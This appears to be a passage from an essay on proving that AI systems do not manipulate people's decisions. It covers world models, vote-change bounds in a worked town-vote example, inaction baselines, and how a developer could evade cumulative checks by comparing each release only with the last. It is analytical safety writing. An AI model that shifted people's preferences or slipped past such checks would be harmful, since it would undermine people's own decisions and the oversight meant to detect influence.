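*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes what such a proof would require. A developer needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what is acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the model. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err toward assuming too many effects. For a system that can influence people, the specification might be that a decision comes out as it would have without the system. The world model would then have to describe how people's preferences respond to the system's actions.

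Critics doubt that anyone can build such models. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about the world is only as reliable as the model connecting its symbols to the world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model in enough detail. The objection is especially strong here because there are no laws for testing a model of how a person's tastes respond to a year of conversation, as there are laws of physics for testing a model of a bridge.

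A limit on how many votes an AI system changed can be enough to certify a particular outcome, even without a full model or an influence-proof voting rule. Suppose a town votes 540 to 460 for a bridge rather than a ferry, and an AI system is known to have changed at most 30 votes. Even if it moved all 30 towards the bridge, the bridge would have won 510 to 490 without it, so the decision stands. If the vote had been 515 to 485, the outcome couldn't be certified, because the ferry might have won without the system.

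The number 30 is hard to justify. Persuasion experiments mostly report average effects, and an average shift of nine points doesn't show how far the most susceptible person could move. A bound measured on this year's models may also be too low for next year's. A safer method is to count contacts and assume that the system could have changed the vote of everyone it talked to. If it talked to 20 residents, it directly changed at most 20 votes, however persuasive it was. But those residents may have persuaded their neighbours, and the bound is useless for a chatbot that the whole town consults.

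A proof also needs an inaction baseline, because the specification refers to what people would have wanted without the system. The EU ban needs one too, because it refers to the decision a person would otherwise have taken. An unexposed group can provide an average baseline, but not one for each person. "Without the system" also needs a definition, since it could mean no AI at all, a competitor's chatbot, or the previous version of the same chatbot.

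A developer could exploit that choice by comparing each new version only with the last. Even if it proves that no release moves anyone's attitudes by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, ten releases could move them by 20 points. Keeping the original baseline would prevent this, but the developer would eventually have to work out what people would want after ten years without the system, when there may be nobody left who has lived that way.
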